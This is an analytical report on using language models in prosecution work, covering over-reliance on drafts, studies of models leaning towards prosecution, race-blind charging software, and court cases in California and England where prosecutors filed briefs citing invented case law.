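Older research on risk scores gives some reason to doubt that legal professionals defer to machines at all. These scores estimate the chance that a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. In a field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges received the score in a random selection of 1,891 cases. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but wrongly released or restricted about as many defendants as they did without the score. The 70% figure alone would overstate their deference, since they would have made many of the same decisions anyway.

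Laboratory studies also found small effects. In one, participants who saw the algorithm's prediction changed their own in only 7% of cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance, and they cite research in which recommendations became less influential over time. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that about half the practitioners who had to use risk tools complied only formally, completing the assessment but often making a decision that did not match it.

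Ignoring an algorithm's recommendation can be as harmful as following it. One simulation of American bail decisions suggested that following an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. But another study found that the score used in the Dane County trial was wrong about reoffending more often than the judges were, so overriding it was often sensible.

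Overrides can be biased. Judges in Virginia departed from a sentencing tool's advice in ways that favoured young defendants and disadvantaged black ones. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a later study of more than 50,000 convictions in the state. The tool's advice reduced jail time, but judges still appeared to discriminate against black offenders.

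Some people reject advice because they dislike its source. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes fieldwork in which prosecutors, judges and police officers felt that new technologies threatened their power to decide. This may be one reason prosecutors in Heilongjiang handled more than half of the suitable cases without their language model.

The findings on risk scores may not apply to a drafted review report. A judge who disagrees with a score can disregard it, while a prosecutor who disagrees with a draft has to rewrite it. The judge also has to learn the facts from other sources, but a draft may be the only account of the facts that the prosecutor reads. Both differences make over-reliance more likely with a language model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left document generation out of their review, so their reassuring conclusion does not cover drafted reports.

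The design of an experiment can also hide the effect of predictions on judges' decisions. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge's response to a prediction as depending partly on how the researchers set up the experiment. For example, a judge who sees scores in half of all cases may start to think in the same terms about the cases without scores. Decisions in the two groups would then look alike even though the scores had changed both.

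### Testing the remedies

*Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, sorts remedies for over-reliance into two kinds. Some make people consider the evidence themselves. Others help them judge how reliable the system is by showing its reasons or how certain it is.

Forming a view before seeing the AI's recommendation belongs to the first kind, and Wu and Lin recommend it for judges. The best direct test comes from outside law. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), cited in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation or a statement of uncertainty. Others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Those three designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations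 and statements of uncertainty did, but participants rated the most effective designs worst.

Choosing a substitute for rice is very different from sentencing, but the result supports having Song enter a proposed sentence before the system displays its own. However, people like to stay consistent with what they have already said. A prosecutor who has committed to ten months may defend that figure even when the system correctly recommends seven, so the prosecutor's own anchor replaces the system's. Writing a view first also requires reading the evidence first, so the office would save less time than it hoped. If Ma is still expected to finish forty files, Ma will enter any plausible number just to see the system's recommendation.

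Showing the reasons for a recommendation is more popular with users but less certain to help. A reason for recommending eight months gives the prosecutor another argument that fits that number, and anchoring seems to work through such arguments. In an earlier study that Nielsen and colleagues describe, highlighting the words that had most influenced an AI summary cut the time needed to check it from 148 to 83 seconds. The two employees who checked the summaries also said they trusted them more. Faster checking and greater trust are welcome if the summaries are right, but they don't show that the employees caught more mistakes.

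It may be better for a model to point reviewers to the evidence than to argue for a conclusion. Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints to assess, with AI highlighting in the text, a one-sentence AI summary, both or neither. Highlighting alone cut the time by 30% without any measured loss of quality. The summary alone made no difference, and adding it to the highlighting reduced the time saved. Highlighting keeps the reader in the original document, where details that a summary might omit are still visible, but it could draw attention away from unmarked lines. The study also used civil complaints, which were much shorter than a police file.

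Showing uncertainty helps only if the stated level is accurate. About 80% of the conclusions that a system labels 80% certain should turn out to be right. Researchers call this calibration, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few studies of risk scores report it. A well-calibrated label would have helped Gao decide what to check, but a high certainty label on a wrong conclusion about the owner's forgiveness would have made Tang's mistake more likely.

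A second reader is useful mainly if they don't see the first reader's decision, because knowing that a colleague approved eight months would anchor them too. Independent readers will also disagree for reasons other than error. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers who compared pairs of judgments for Mehmood and colleagues agreed on which was better only 73% of the time. Second readers would probably agree more often on whether the file contains a letter of forgiveness than on whether the courier deserves six months or eight, so an office with little time for second readings should use it to check the facts.

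Training worked in Pakistan, mainly by changing what judges asked JudgeGPT to do. Trained judges used it more for improving text and summarising, and less for open legal questions, where models are more likely to invent an answer. The course treated summarising as low-risk. That may be true of a judge's own notes, but it would be bad advice for a prosecutor summarising a police file, as the Leeds bar fight shows.

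The exercise with planted errors suggested earlier would measure the problem most directly, and it may also keep reviewers alert. Airports do something similar when they add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The exercise should include some correct drafts and count the correct passages that prosecutors reject, because a prosecutor who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

The same exercise could test the other remedies. Suppose prosecutors accept 40% of planted errors when they see the draft first, and 25% when they have to form a view beforehand. With one planted error per prosecutor, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference is about:

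(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.40 − 0.25)² ≈ 149

So the trial would need about 300 prosecutors. More than 700 Chinese procuratorates already use these systems, and one volunteer each from fewer than half of them would be enough.

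## Analysis that leans towards prosecution

The easiest errors to plant in such an exercise are false statements, such as a confession the suspect never made, but a draft can also mislead when every statement in it is true. Suppose the courier's file supports five facts: the camera recorded the courier taking the bicycle, the courier opened the lock with a key, the owner denies lending the bicycle, the courier says the owner lent it, and the courier has an earlier conviction for theft.

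One draft mentions the key but recommends a charge, because the owner denies the loan and a convicted thief has a reason to invent one. The other mentions the denial and the conviction but recommends asking for the owner's messages first, because a thief would not usually have the key. Both drafts include all five facts, cite the right law and link to the right pages, so Tang could follow every link in either one and find nothing to correct.

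The drafts differ only in how much weight they give each fact, and a link cannot show whether that weight is right. The first draft may be a reasonable opinion about this courier, but it is a problem if a model writes that kind of draft in nearly every case. A prosecutor who sees one draft at a time is unlikely to notice this pattern, so detecting it requires testing the model on many cases.

### More than 140,000 charging memos

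The largest such test is the ChatGPT experiment by Pulvino and colleagues, who expected to find racial bias. They requested police reports from 2022 and 2023 and randomly chose 20 from Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City. All the reports described an arrest for shoplifting, drug possession or possession with intent to sell.

The researchers made 30 versions of each report, 15 with a name common among Black men and 15 with a name common among White men. They also stated the suspect's race and gender, as real police reports do. Then they wrote a second version of each report with a legal flaw. Eight of the flaws were minor, such as a small inconsistency. Four were moderate and might create reasonable doubt about part of the case, and eight were serious enough to undermine the whole case.

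The model wrote a memo about each version in response to each of four prompts. In two, the user was a prosecutor deciding whether to file charges, and in the other two, a defence lawyer. Each role had a short prompt and a detailed one, which asked for sections on the law, the facts and the reasons for the recommendation. The researchers repeated every request 30 times, for a total of about 20 × 30 × 2 × 4 × 30 = 144,000 memos.

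The model also scored each case on a 100-point scale. A score above 50 favoured filing charges, and a lower one favoured dismissal or diversion, which sends the suspect to a programme such as counselling instead of court. The researchers compared average scores and searched the memos for words about public safety, rehabilitation, personal responsibility and legal problems.

The suspect's race made almost no difference to the scores. Cases with White suspects averaged less than half a point higher, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. But the model's scores leaned towards prosecution for both groups, averaging well above 70 for the original reports. The case of a school student caught with a marijuana vape averaged 68.5, and the case of a person accused of shoplifting $13 worth of goods averaged 70.9. Many American prosecution offices would divert or dismiss such cases.

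The model identified some obvious problems. When a report stated that the police had the wrong people, one memo advised the prosecutor to "dismiss the case due to the misidentification of the suspects". But in another report, officers stopped someone only for handing out flyers on a public sidewalk and then found one or two grams of crack cocaine. A court would probably exclude the drugs because the search was unlawful. The memo still recommended prosecution, citing the "public interest in prosecuting drug-related crimes".

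There may well be such a public interest, so checking the memo's statements one by one would not expose the mistake. The memo should have dealt with the search first, because there is hardly a case without the drugs. Even when a memo mentioned a legal problem, the model recommended prosecution 36% of the time.

### How the prompts changed the scores

With the detailed prompts, cases scored 6.6 points higher when the user was a prosecutor than when the user was a defence lawyer. The short prompts raised scores by about 11 points for defence lawyers and 7 for prosecutors. Some of that increase may come from the scale, because the short prompts asked for a score out of ten.

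The next table shows how many points each type of flaw took off the average score, calculated from the regression that Pulvino and colleagues published.

| Prompt | Minor flaw | Moderate flaw | Severe flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence lawyer, detailed | 4.0 | 5.8 | 35.2 |
| Prosecutor, detailed | 4.1 | 6.1 | 31.7 |
| Prosecutor, short | 2.5 | 2.6 | 27.7 |
| Defence lawyer, short | 1.8 | 1.2 | 15.0 |

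The small reductions in score for minor flaws are defensible, since the researchers chose flaws that left the main evidence intact. The small reduction for moderate flaws is more worrying, because evidence that might create reasonable doubt should lower a score by more than six points. Only four reports had a moderate flaw, though. Severe flaws lowered scores a lot, especially with the detailed prompts, and only they brought average scores below 50. A prosecutor using this model would therefore have done better to ask for a detailed analysis.

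The results for defence lawyers are weaker evidence of a lean towards prosecution than they appear, because those prompts asked what the prosecutor was likely to do. One memo predicted a prosecution for drug possession even though the substance had not tested positive for cocaine. That evidence would be a poor basis for a charge, but the prediction could still be accurate.

The experiment also did not include human prosecutors for comparison. Prosecutors in a strict office might have scored the original reports just as high, and the prompts did not include any office's policy on minor offences. The flawed reports are better evidence, because an unlawful search is a problem under any policy. The word searches are the weakest part, because the public safety list includes "security" and "order", and a memo could match it by mentioning a shop's security guard or using the phrase "in order to".

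Pulvino and colleagues suggest that the lean towards prosecution comes from the training text. Police and prosecutors publish charges and press releases, and journalists write articles based on them, but cases that prosecutors drop leave little public text.

Pulvino and colleagues published the experiment in January 2026, but the model they tested was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in March 2023. They expect newer models to reason better about law but to have biases of their own, possibly including racial biases if the models pick up cues that GPT-3.5 missed. The experiment is good evidence that a widely used model can lean towards prosecution, but current models need to be tested separately.

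### Newer models on charging decisions

Such a test needs plenty of cases that prosecutors decided not to pursue, because a program that always recommended prosecution would have matched about 80% of the decisions Chinese procuratorates made in 2025.

*The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by reporting results separately for each type of decision. LJP stands for legal judgment prediction, a common test that uses only cases that reached court. The researchers collected 4,630 published decisions by Chinese procuratorates, covering 190 offences. Seven models had to choose between prosecution and three grounds for not prosecuting: insufficient evidence, no criminal liability, and an offence too minor to need punishment.

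The researchers scored the models with F1, a measure that penalises both missing cases of a given type and wrongly assigning other cases to it:

F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + missed + wrongly included)

The best model for each type scored 0.93 out of 1 on prosecutions, 0.83 on insufficient evidence, 0.61 on no liability and 0.58 on minor offences. Rare types tend to score lower because a few wrongly included cases can outnumber the correct ones.

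A smaller test allows an estimate of whether the models favoured prosecution, which these scores do not show. It used 100 cases, of which procuratorates had prosecuted 25 and dropped 75. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 0.84 for the dropped cases as a group and 0.68 for the prosecuted ones. Those scores correspond to an average of 56.3 correct answers on the 75 dropped cases and 22.7 on the 25 prosecuted ones. GPT-5.4 therefore recommended prosecution in about 25% of the cases that prosecutors had dropped, and recommended dropping about 9% of those they had prosecuted. The same calculation gives 20% and 7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models seem to have leaned towards prosecution, although a sample with only 25 prosecuted cases is too small to show precisely how far.

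One error Lu and colleagues describe resembles the problem with the flyers memo. A driver caused a fatal accident, surrendered to the police, compensated the victim's family and obtained their forgiveness. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the test, identified the right offence and the surrender, but treated the mitigating facts only as reasons for a lighter sentence. The procuratorate decided that the driver did not need to be punished.

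In another case, an official had certified a nephew's sheep farm for a 100,000-yuan subsidy although the farm did not qualify. The procuratorate found too little evidence that the official meant to take the money, since the official denied it and had never controlled the funds. The model treated the same evidence as conclusive. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such errors are.

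One worked example of each type of decision improved the F1 score for minor offences in four of the five models tested this way. An office could easily do the same with its own closed cases. However, the models in this study read facts taken from the procuratorates' final documents, which are much tidier than a police file. The companies behind these models have since released newer ones.

### Adding a defence lawyer

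Another way to correct a lean towards prosecution is to have the model argue against itself. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) tested this on 3,412 criminal judgments from South Korea. The model first considers whether the act fits the offence, then whether something such as self-defence justifies it, and finally whether the person can be held responsible. At each step, the same model takes the role of a defence lawyer and looks for reasonable doubt before deciding.

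| Model | Innocent defendants found guilty, without and with the lawyer | Guilty defendants acquitted, without and with the lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 84% → 17% | 10% → 31% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 90% → 30% | 1% → 36% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 37% → 46% | 45% → 19% |

The lawyer greatly reduced false findings of guilt in two of the models but increased them in Llama. The two models with fewer false findings also acquitted many more guilty people, which Jeong and Lee accept because a wrongful conviction is harder to undo than a wrongful acquittal. All three models are small and old. In two stronger commercial models, the rate of false findings fell by less, from 60% to 58% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 77% to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

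The defence lawyer's one-sided role seems to matter. On a set of Chinese cases, Qwen wrongly found 23% of innocent defendants guilty with the defence lawyer and 56% with a general critic instead. In the Leeds bar fight, a defence lawyer would look for the bottle, whereas a general critic might only check that the case for a punch was coherent.

An office could give prosecutors the defence arguments without the model's verdict and let them decide, which would avoid some of the false acquittals.

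Further training can work very well for a narrower legal question. In *Prose and Cons*, Abrams and Choi trained GPT-4.1 on police stops that lawyers had classified as legal or illegal, using a collection of 41,332 stops from 2012 to 2023. The trained model identified illegal stops with over 90% accuracy overall and 95% accuracy on the 85% of cases where it was most confident. If overall accuracy were exactly 90%, accuracy on the remaining 15% would be about 62%. An office could send those cases to a lawyer. Such a model might well have identified the unlawful stop in the flyers case, but it would not decide whether a $13 theft deserves prosecution.

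### Sympathy, victims and assigned roles

Tests of models as judges and jurors suggest other ways their analysis could become one-sided. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. How sympathetic the defendant seemed influenced the judges but not the model, which followed precedent. Ignoring sympathy is a strength when the law makes it irrelevant, but a prosecutor deciding whether to divert a first-time shoplifter is supposed to consider personal circumstances. A model that gave them no weight would recommend charges too often.

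*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5. A person's prestige influenced the models less than it influences people, but the models showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of someone's character because they have suffered a wrong. In the courier's case, this could lead a model to trust the owner's denial more than the evidence justifies.

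GPT-3.5's scores changed only modestly with the user's role, but a role given to the model itself can have a larger effect. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models act as jurors with different political views and collected 432,000 decisions. Emotional appeals by the defendant could backfire, because the simulated jurors sometimes took them as signs of guilt. The assigned views strongly affected how severe the verdicts were, so an office that told its model to be "tough on crime" might get harsher analysis in every case without any visible error.

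### Race-blind charging in California

Some American prosecutors already use a language model to reduce bias in their decisions. Section 741 of California's Penal Code, in force since January 2025, requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a file with information about race removed. They then review the complete file, and the office must record any difference between the two decisions. *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* (Poggio, 2025) describes how this was working by July 2025.

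The Computational Policy Lab, a university research group, supplied free redaction software to 34 of California's 58 counties. One program extracts the text of police reports and witness statements, including handwriting. GPT-4 then removes references to race and physical appearance, along with names, addresses, neighbourhoods and business names, which can hint at someone's race. This takes one or two minutes. The software cannot redact photographs or video, so prosecutors either leave these for the second review or exclude the case if the images are essential.

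Some offices missed the January deadline because of technical problems or a lack of money. San Francisco's district attorney estimated that software and about seven new staff would cost $1.4 million, which the state had not provided. Offices using the lab's software reported spending about 20% more time on each case with a blind review, although this figure is anecdotal.

A study of Yolo County, which began redaction in 2021 and handles 8,000 to 10,000 cases a year, found no statistically significant difference in charging by race. This is reassuring about the county's decisions, but it does not show that redaction made them fairer, because prosecutors may have charged people equally before it began. A randomised trial in Jackson County, Missouri, should be more informative. California planned to compile its 2025 data during 2026.

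Hiding race would do little about a model that favours charging everyone, because a prosecutor using its memo could make a race-blind decision and still charge too many people. When Pulvino and colleagues removed race and gender from their reports, the output did not noticeably change.

A model that leans towards prosecution equally for everyone can also widen the racial gap in the number of people charged. Suppose the police arrest 200 Black people and 100 White people for minor offences, and the model's lean raises the charging rate from 60% to 75% in both groups. The prosecutor would charge 30 more Black people and 15 more White people. Public defenders in California made a related criticism of the law, arguing that racial bias has already affected who was arrested by the time the prosecutor opens the file.

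Redaction can also hide something a prosecutor needs to know, such as signs that officers stopped someone because of their race. The second review is supposed to catch this. Pulvino and colleagues also cite research suggesting that some prosecutors use their discretion to offset racial disparities in arrests, which they can't do while they don't know a suspect's race.

*LLMs on Trial* (2025) found that the output of one model, Mistral NeMo, varied with irrelevant details other than race, including the prosecutor's religion and the judge's gender. Some of these results may be due to chance, because the researchers tested many traits.

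### Whether the assistant should take the prosecutor's side

A supporter of these tools could object that a prosecutor's assistant should argue for prosecution. In an adversarial trial, each side makes its own case, and nobody criticises a defence lawyer's assistant for looking only for reasons to acquit. On this view, the flyers memo served its purpose, and the defence could raise the unlawful search later.

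The argument works for a closing speech but not for a charging memo, because a supervisor reads the memo to decide whether to bring a case at all, and no defence lawyer sees it. The detailed prosecutor prompt reflected this, with instructions to evaluate all relevant factors and choose between charges and diversion.

Under American professional standards, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Special Topics in Ethics*, a prosecutor's primary duty is to seek justice, "not merely to convict". This duty expressly includes deciding not to bring charges when appropriate. In *Berger v. United States* (1935), the US Supreme Court similarly held that the government's interest in a criminal case is in seeing justice done, not in winning.

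Even a prosecutor who cared only about winning would need a balanced memo. If the court excluded the drugs found on the person with the flyers, the prosecution would probably fail. In England, the Crown Prosecution Service has to consider what the defence will say in order to judge whether a conviction is realistic.

The defence may also never get the chance to correct a one-sided memo. More than 90% of American criminal convictions follow a guilty plea, so a suspect may accept a deal before anyone challenges the search in court.

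Once a prosecutor has fairly decided to charge, a model can reasonably help argue the case, as long as the office still discloses evidence that favours the defence. One-sided drafts can also be useful before charging, if the prosecutor asks for the strongest case for charging and the strongest case against it. In the courier's case, one draft would emphasise the earlier conviction and the other would emphasise the key. The prosecutor would know that both were arguments, and would have to decide which was stronger.

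## Invented case law and other documented errors

An invented authority is a case, quotation or statute cited in a legal document that does not exist or does not say what is claimed. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up the citation, so this error is much easier to prove than a model's leaning towards prosecution. That leaning is hard to prove from a single memo, because a careful prosecutor might have written the same thing.

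Invented cases are also unusually good evidence about review. When a report cites one, neither the prosecutor who signed the report nor any supervisor who approved it can have read the case, whereas a citation to a real case does not show whether the prosecutor read it.

### Six briefs in Nevada County

The best-documented errors come from Nevada County, a small county in California, where the district attorney's office filed six briefs with false citations in four criminal cases between August and November 2025. The fullest account is *Petitioner's Reply in Support of Motion for Sanctions and Proposed Order* (Santina, White and colleagues, 2026), a court filing for Kyle Kjoller, one of the four defendants. His lawyers, from the non-profit organisation Civil Rights Corps, were asking the court to penalise the prosecutors. The filing's dates and quotations refer to court papers that the other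 side could check, but its claims about the motives of the office's leaders are argument.

The earliest of the six briefs, filed on 8 August, opposed a request by a defendant named Turner to exclude evidence. It attributed quotations to four cases, but the quoted words do not appear in any case. The judge noticed, and at a hearing on 28 August warned Lydia Stuart, the office's second-in-command, about the dangers of AI. Stuart said she had no information about how the material "wound up in the brief". The office asked that same day to withdraw the brief.

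Stuart later declared that the office had immediately warned its lawyers not to rely on AI in legal work and told them to check their old filings. One of those filings was a 13 August brief by Madison Maxwell, a deputy in her first job after law school. It opposed a defendant's request for mental health diversion, which offers treatment in place of prosecution. Maxwell had cited 12 cases and constitutional provisions, and according to Santina and colleagues, only one existed and was accurate throughout the brief. The office did not report the brief to the court.

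On 4 September, a week after the judge's warning, Maxwell filed an answer in Kjoller's case. Kjoller was in jail awaiting trial on firearms charges and had asked the state's Court of Appeal to review his detention. The answer cited three cases that do not exist. Their reference numbers led to real cases about whether a butter knife counts as a deadly weapon, arbitration and a worker's status as a contractor, and insurance against uninsured drivers. Maxwell had declared under penalty of perjury that she had read the answer and that its contents were true. A week later she filed a brief in another diversion case with nearly the same errors as the August brief.

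Defence lawyers found the errors in all of Maxwell's briefs. On 13 November she filed amended versions in the two diversion cases, but these kept several of the original errors. In one place, she had replaced an invented reference with a real case but left the sentence citing it unchanged, and the real case does not support that sentence. Four days later, Stuart assured the trial court that the errors "have been corrected".

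The replacement did not address the underlying problem. If the case cited for a statement of law does not exist, the statement itself is in doubt. A lawyer who just looks for a real case to replace it is assuming that the model was right about the law and wrong only about the source.

The table shows how long the four original briefs stayed in use. The office replaced the two amended ones in January 2026.

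| Brief | Filed | Who found the errors | Days from discovery to full correction or withdrawal | Days from filing to full correction or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | 8 August | Judge | 0 | 20 |
| August diversion case | 13 August | Defence | 67 | 145 |
| Kjoller | 4 September | Defence | 163 | 176 |
| September diversion case | 11 September | Defence | 64 | 126 |

The prosecutors found none of these errors themselves. The judge's warning did not shorten the delays, since each of the three later corrections came more than two months after the defence had pointed out the error.

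### Browser tabs and real page numbers

In September, Maxwell told the Court of Appeal that her citations contained errors but that "the errored citations belong to real cases". Daily Journal's *Prosecutor accused of AI hallucinations in habeas brief* quotes an email from Carson White, one of Kjoller's lawyers, about a conversation with Maxwell. According to White, she said that she was reading the cases for other motions, had them open in several browser tabs and was working too fast. In November, she told the trial court that she had typed one non-existent case name herself and had put quotation marks around words she meant to italicise.

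The citations led to real cases, but this is weak evidence that AI did not produce them. American lawyers identify a case by its volume and first page. The volumes are full, so almost any plausible volume and page number will fall inside some real case. A model may also reproduce a real reference from its training and attach it to an invented name. The lawyer's denial in *United States v. Hayes*, a federal case in California, had the same weakness. The brief cited a nonexistent "United States v. Harris", but a real case called *Harris v. Murray* starts on the page it gave.

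A prosecutor could have been reading the real butter knife case for an assault prosecution, so the browser tabs might explain that citation. They are a poor explanation for the citation to a contractor's dispute with a scooter company, which a prosecutor would have had less obvious reason to read.

Maxwell also told the trial court that she had copied one citation from another brief without checking it. This explanation may be more important than her others because, if it is true, an invented case can spread through an office without further use of AI, and a prosecutor who copies it can honestly deny having used a language model. The nearly identical errors in the two diversion cases fit this pattern. Four months later, the office had still not identified the brief she said she had copied from.

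The office's leaders at first supported the claim of human error. District Attorney Jesse Wilson admitted in November that AI had played a part in the Turner brief but denied that it had in Kjoller's case or the August diversion case. Stuart told Kjoller's public defender, Thomas Angell, that it might be unethical to seek sanctions (penalties such as fines) by suggesting AI use without a good basis. She later described the conversation as "inquisitive" and said she had only noted the general principle that unfounded motions can themselves lead to sanctions.

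Summaries of the case differ on how many citations were false. GovTech reported in November 2025 that Kjoller's lawyers had identified six cases in the bail brief that appeared to be invented by AI. In their March 2026 filing, the lawyers counted three non-existent cases in the same brief and treated the misuse of real cases separately.

### From the state Supreme Court to a referee

Kjoller's detention was reconsidered despite the invented cases. At the Lectern's *Supreme Court orders sanctions hearing about DA’s alleged AI briefing* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal gave notice that it might rule for him. The trial court then reversed itself and held a new bail hearing, and the Court of Appeal dismissed his petition because nothing remained to decide. He was later convicted at trial on firearms charges.

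The Court of Appeal also twice refused to impose sanctions. According to the ABA Journal, Angell had asked for $23,000 in lawyers' fees for the time spent uncovering the errors. The public defender's office, which had less than half the district attorney's budget, therefore paid for checking that was the prosecution's job.

On 14 January 2026, the California Supreme Court sent the question of sanctions back to the Court of Appeal. It ordered that court to have the district attorney explain why sanctions should not be imposed, and allowed it to appoint a referee to hear evidence.

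The office replied on 27 February. It accepted that the citations bore "all the markings" of AI inventions and moved to withdraw its answer in Kjoller's case, but argued that sanctions were unnecessary because it had solved the problem. It said two deputies had made the errors over about four weeks, before the office adopted AI research tools. But the four original briefs were filed over almost five weeks, and the amended ones came two months later.

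The office also said an audit of briefs from the previous 18 months had found only "minor or non-substantive citation issues". The audit would be valuable evidence if outsiders could examine it. Santina and colleagues object that the office did not disclose how many briefs it checked, how it chose them or how it ruled out AI as a cause. They also point out that the office had used similar words, "citation inaccuracies", for errors that it now accepted looked AI-generated.

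In a statement published by YubaNet, the office describes an AI policy that every employee has acknowledged, training for its lawyers and a coordinator to oversee the use of AI. These measures are reasonable, but a policy alone does not ensure that someone looks up the citations in each brief. The office issued its policy on 10 November, three days before Maxwell filed the two amended briefs that still contained errors.

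In a sworn declaration in August 2026, Maxwell said that Stuart had urged prosecutors to use AI without providing a policy or training, that junior lawyers worked with little or no oversight, and that a supervisor had refused to let her immediately report the mistakes and apologise (Johnson, 2026, *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*). Maxwell was arguing against sanctions, so she had an interest in blaming the office. The office also had an interest in blaming two deputies.

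In the same declaration, Maxwell said she had used generative AI to edit documents and had not known that it could insert non-existent cases. She could not say which errors came from AI, which from her own drafting and which from the effects of an illness. If she did use AI only for editing, the order of work may have contributed to the errors. A lawyer who checks the citations and then asks a model to improve the wording may see no reason to check them again. Because the model can insert false citations during that edit, they have to be checked after it.

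Her account is hard to reconcile with Stuart's. Stuart said the office had warned its lawyers about AI immediately after the 28 August hearing, and Maxwell filed the answer in Kjoller's case on 4 September. The warning may not have reached Maxwell, or may not have mentioned invented cases, or one of the two accounts may be wrong. The office's emails from that week would probably show which explanation is right.

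Johnson reported on the news site CalMatters on 20 August that the Court of Appeal had appointed a judge to investigate. Civil Rights Corps' *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations* says only that the court had announced that it intended to appoint a referee to take evidence and make findings about sanctions. No one had yet established which program Maxwell had used, when her supervisors first suspected AI, or whether other briefs contained the same kind of error. According to CalMatters, Maxwell had resigned in May and moved to the district attorney's office in nearby Sutter County.

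Courts have punished other lawyers faster. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for invented quotations, and called the amount conservative because the lawyer had expressed remorse and had not acted deliberately. In *Hayes*, a lawyer called an invented case an "inadvertent citation error". The judge fined the lawyer, referred the lawyer to the state bar and had the order sent to every judge in the district. In January 2026, a New York court found that a supervising lawyer had broken professional rules because of a subordinate's invented citations. The supervisor had not understood the technology well enough to oversee the work.

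Other prosecution offices are watching, so the district attorney's argument that a penalty would deter nobody is unconvincing, even though the office's own lawyers may well have learned their lesson. A fine could also repay the defence for its time. The stronger argument for waiting is that the court does not yet know whom to penalise. Fining Maxwell alone would be unfair if her account of the supervision is true, and too lenient if it is not.

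### A child's prosecution and a case called *R v J*

In Nevada County, the false citations were in briefs that the other side received and could check. The error in *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions* was in an internal record, which the defence saw only because it had gone to court.

In April 2024 police arrested a boy, whom the court calls LYC, over an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. The CPS decided in October 2025 to charge him, and his solicitors asked for a review of that decision in February 2026. Bot Mutiny, citing the High Court's judgment, reports that on 21 April 2026 a Senior Crown Prosecutor decided to continue the prosecution and wrote a record of the reasons. A Chief Crown Prosecutor, one of the service's most senior lawyers, confirmed the decision six days later.

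The boy's lawyers had taken the case to the High Court by 15 July, when the court issued *LYC -v- The Director of Public Prosecutions (anonymity order)* (2026). The CPS sent them the written record on 7 October, 13 days before the hearing. The record referred three times to a Court of Appeal decision called *R v J*, supposedly number 3529 of 2024. The record was more than five months old when the lawyers looked for the decision and found that it did not exist.

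The number 3,529 might have made a careful reader suspicious, because it would be a very high count of criminal judgments for that court in one recent year. Even without knowing this, anyone could have checked the number in a free public database of judgments in less than a minute.

After the defence discovered the error, the prosecutor explained in a witness statement that she had meant a real case from 15 years earlier. The two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026) reports that they still dismissed the claim on 29 October and held that the matter made no difference to the outcome.

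The court was deciding only whether the decision to prosecute was lawful, and a decision can be lawful on its other grounds even if one of its sources does not exist. *R v J* may still have influenced the prosecutor in April. She may have known the older case and found the wrong name for it, in which case her reasoning would have been the same. Or she may have taken the legal proposition from a search result and found a real case for it only after the defence objected. The Chief Crown Prosecutor's confirmation does not help show which happened, because whoever gave it cannot have read *R v J* either.

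The Guardian reported its understanding that an AI answer in an internet search had supplied the case. This is plausible, since search engines now place such answers above the ordinary results and a user can copy a citation from one in seconds. But the judgment did not trace the citation to AI, and no court has tested the newspaper's account.

*Закон і Бізнес* (2026), a Ukrainian legal newspaper, summarised the Guardian's report and included the CPS's response. The CPS said that it does not use AI to make legal decisions and that a human has to check AI output. It had carried out an internal review and reminded staff to take case law only from reliable legal sources. This reminder is more useful than the rule about checking AI output, because a prosecutor who reads an answer at the top of a search page may not think of this as using AI but can easily tell that the page is not a law report.

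### The extradition case

The CPS had already admitted in February 2026 that one of its lawyers had cited non-existent decisions in an extradition case, and that AI had probably generated them. LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026), published in July, describes two invented cases in the service's written submissions to the High Court. It probably concerns the same case at a later stage, since Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, counts *LYC* as a repeat of an earlier incident.

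The CPS said that its lawyer's use of AI was the likely explanation but, unlike the district attorney in the Turner case, did not confirm it. LawFuel's headline presents the AI use as fact.

In extradition cases, the CPS usually argues for the foreign state that wants the person back. A false precedent could therefore help send someone abroad, where an English court could no longer correct the mistake.

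The prosecutor in *LYC* wrote the record about two months after the February admission. The timing was similar in Nevada County, where an office warned its staff and then filed another false brief within a week. In both places, a general warning to lawyers did not ensure that anyone checked the next document. The High Court had also warned the profession in June 2025 that misusing AI could lead to anything from a public reprimand to contempt proceedings or a referral to the police.

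### A victim statement aimed at the highest sentence

In *R v Gibson*, decided by the Court of Appeal in England in 2026, a police officer had Microsoft Copilot write a victim statement aimed at securing the highest sentence, and the prosecution relied on it.

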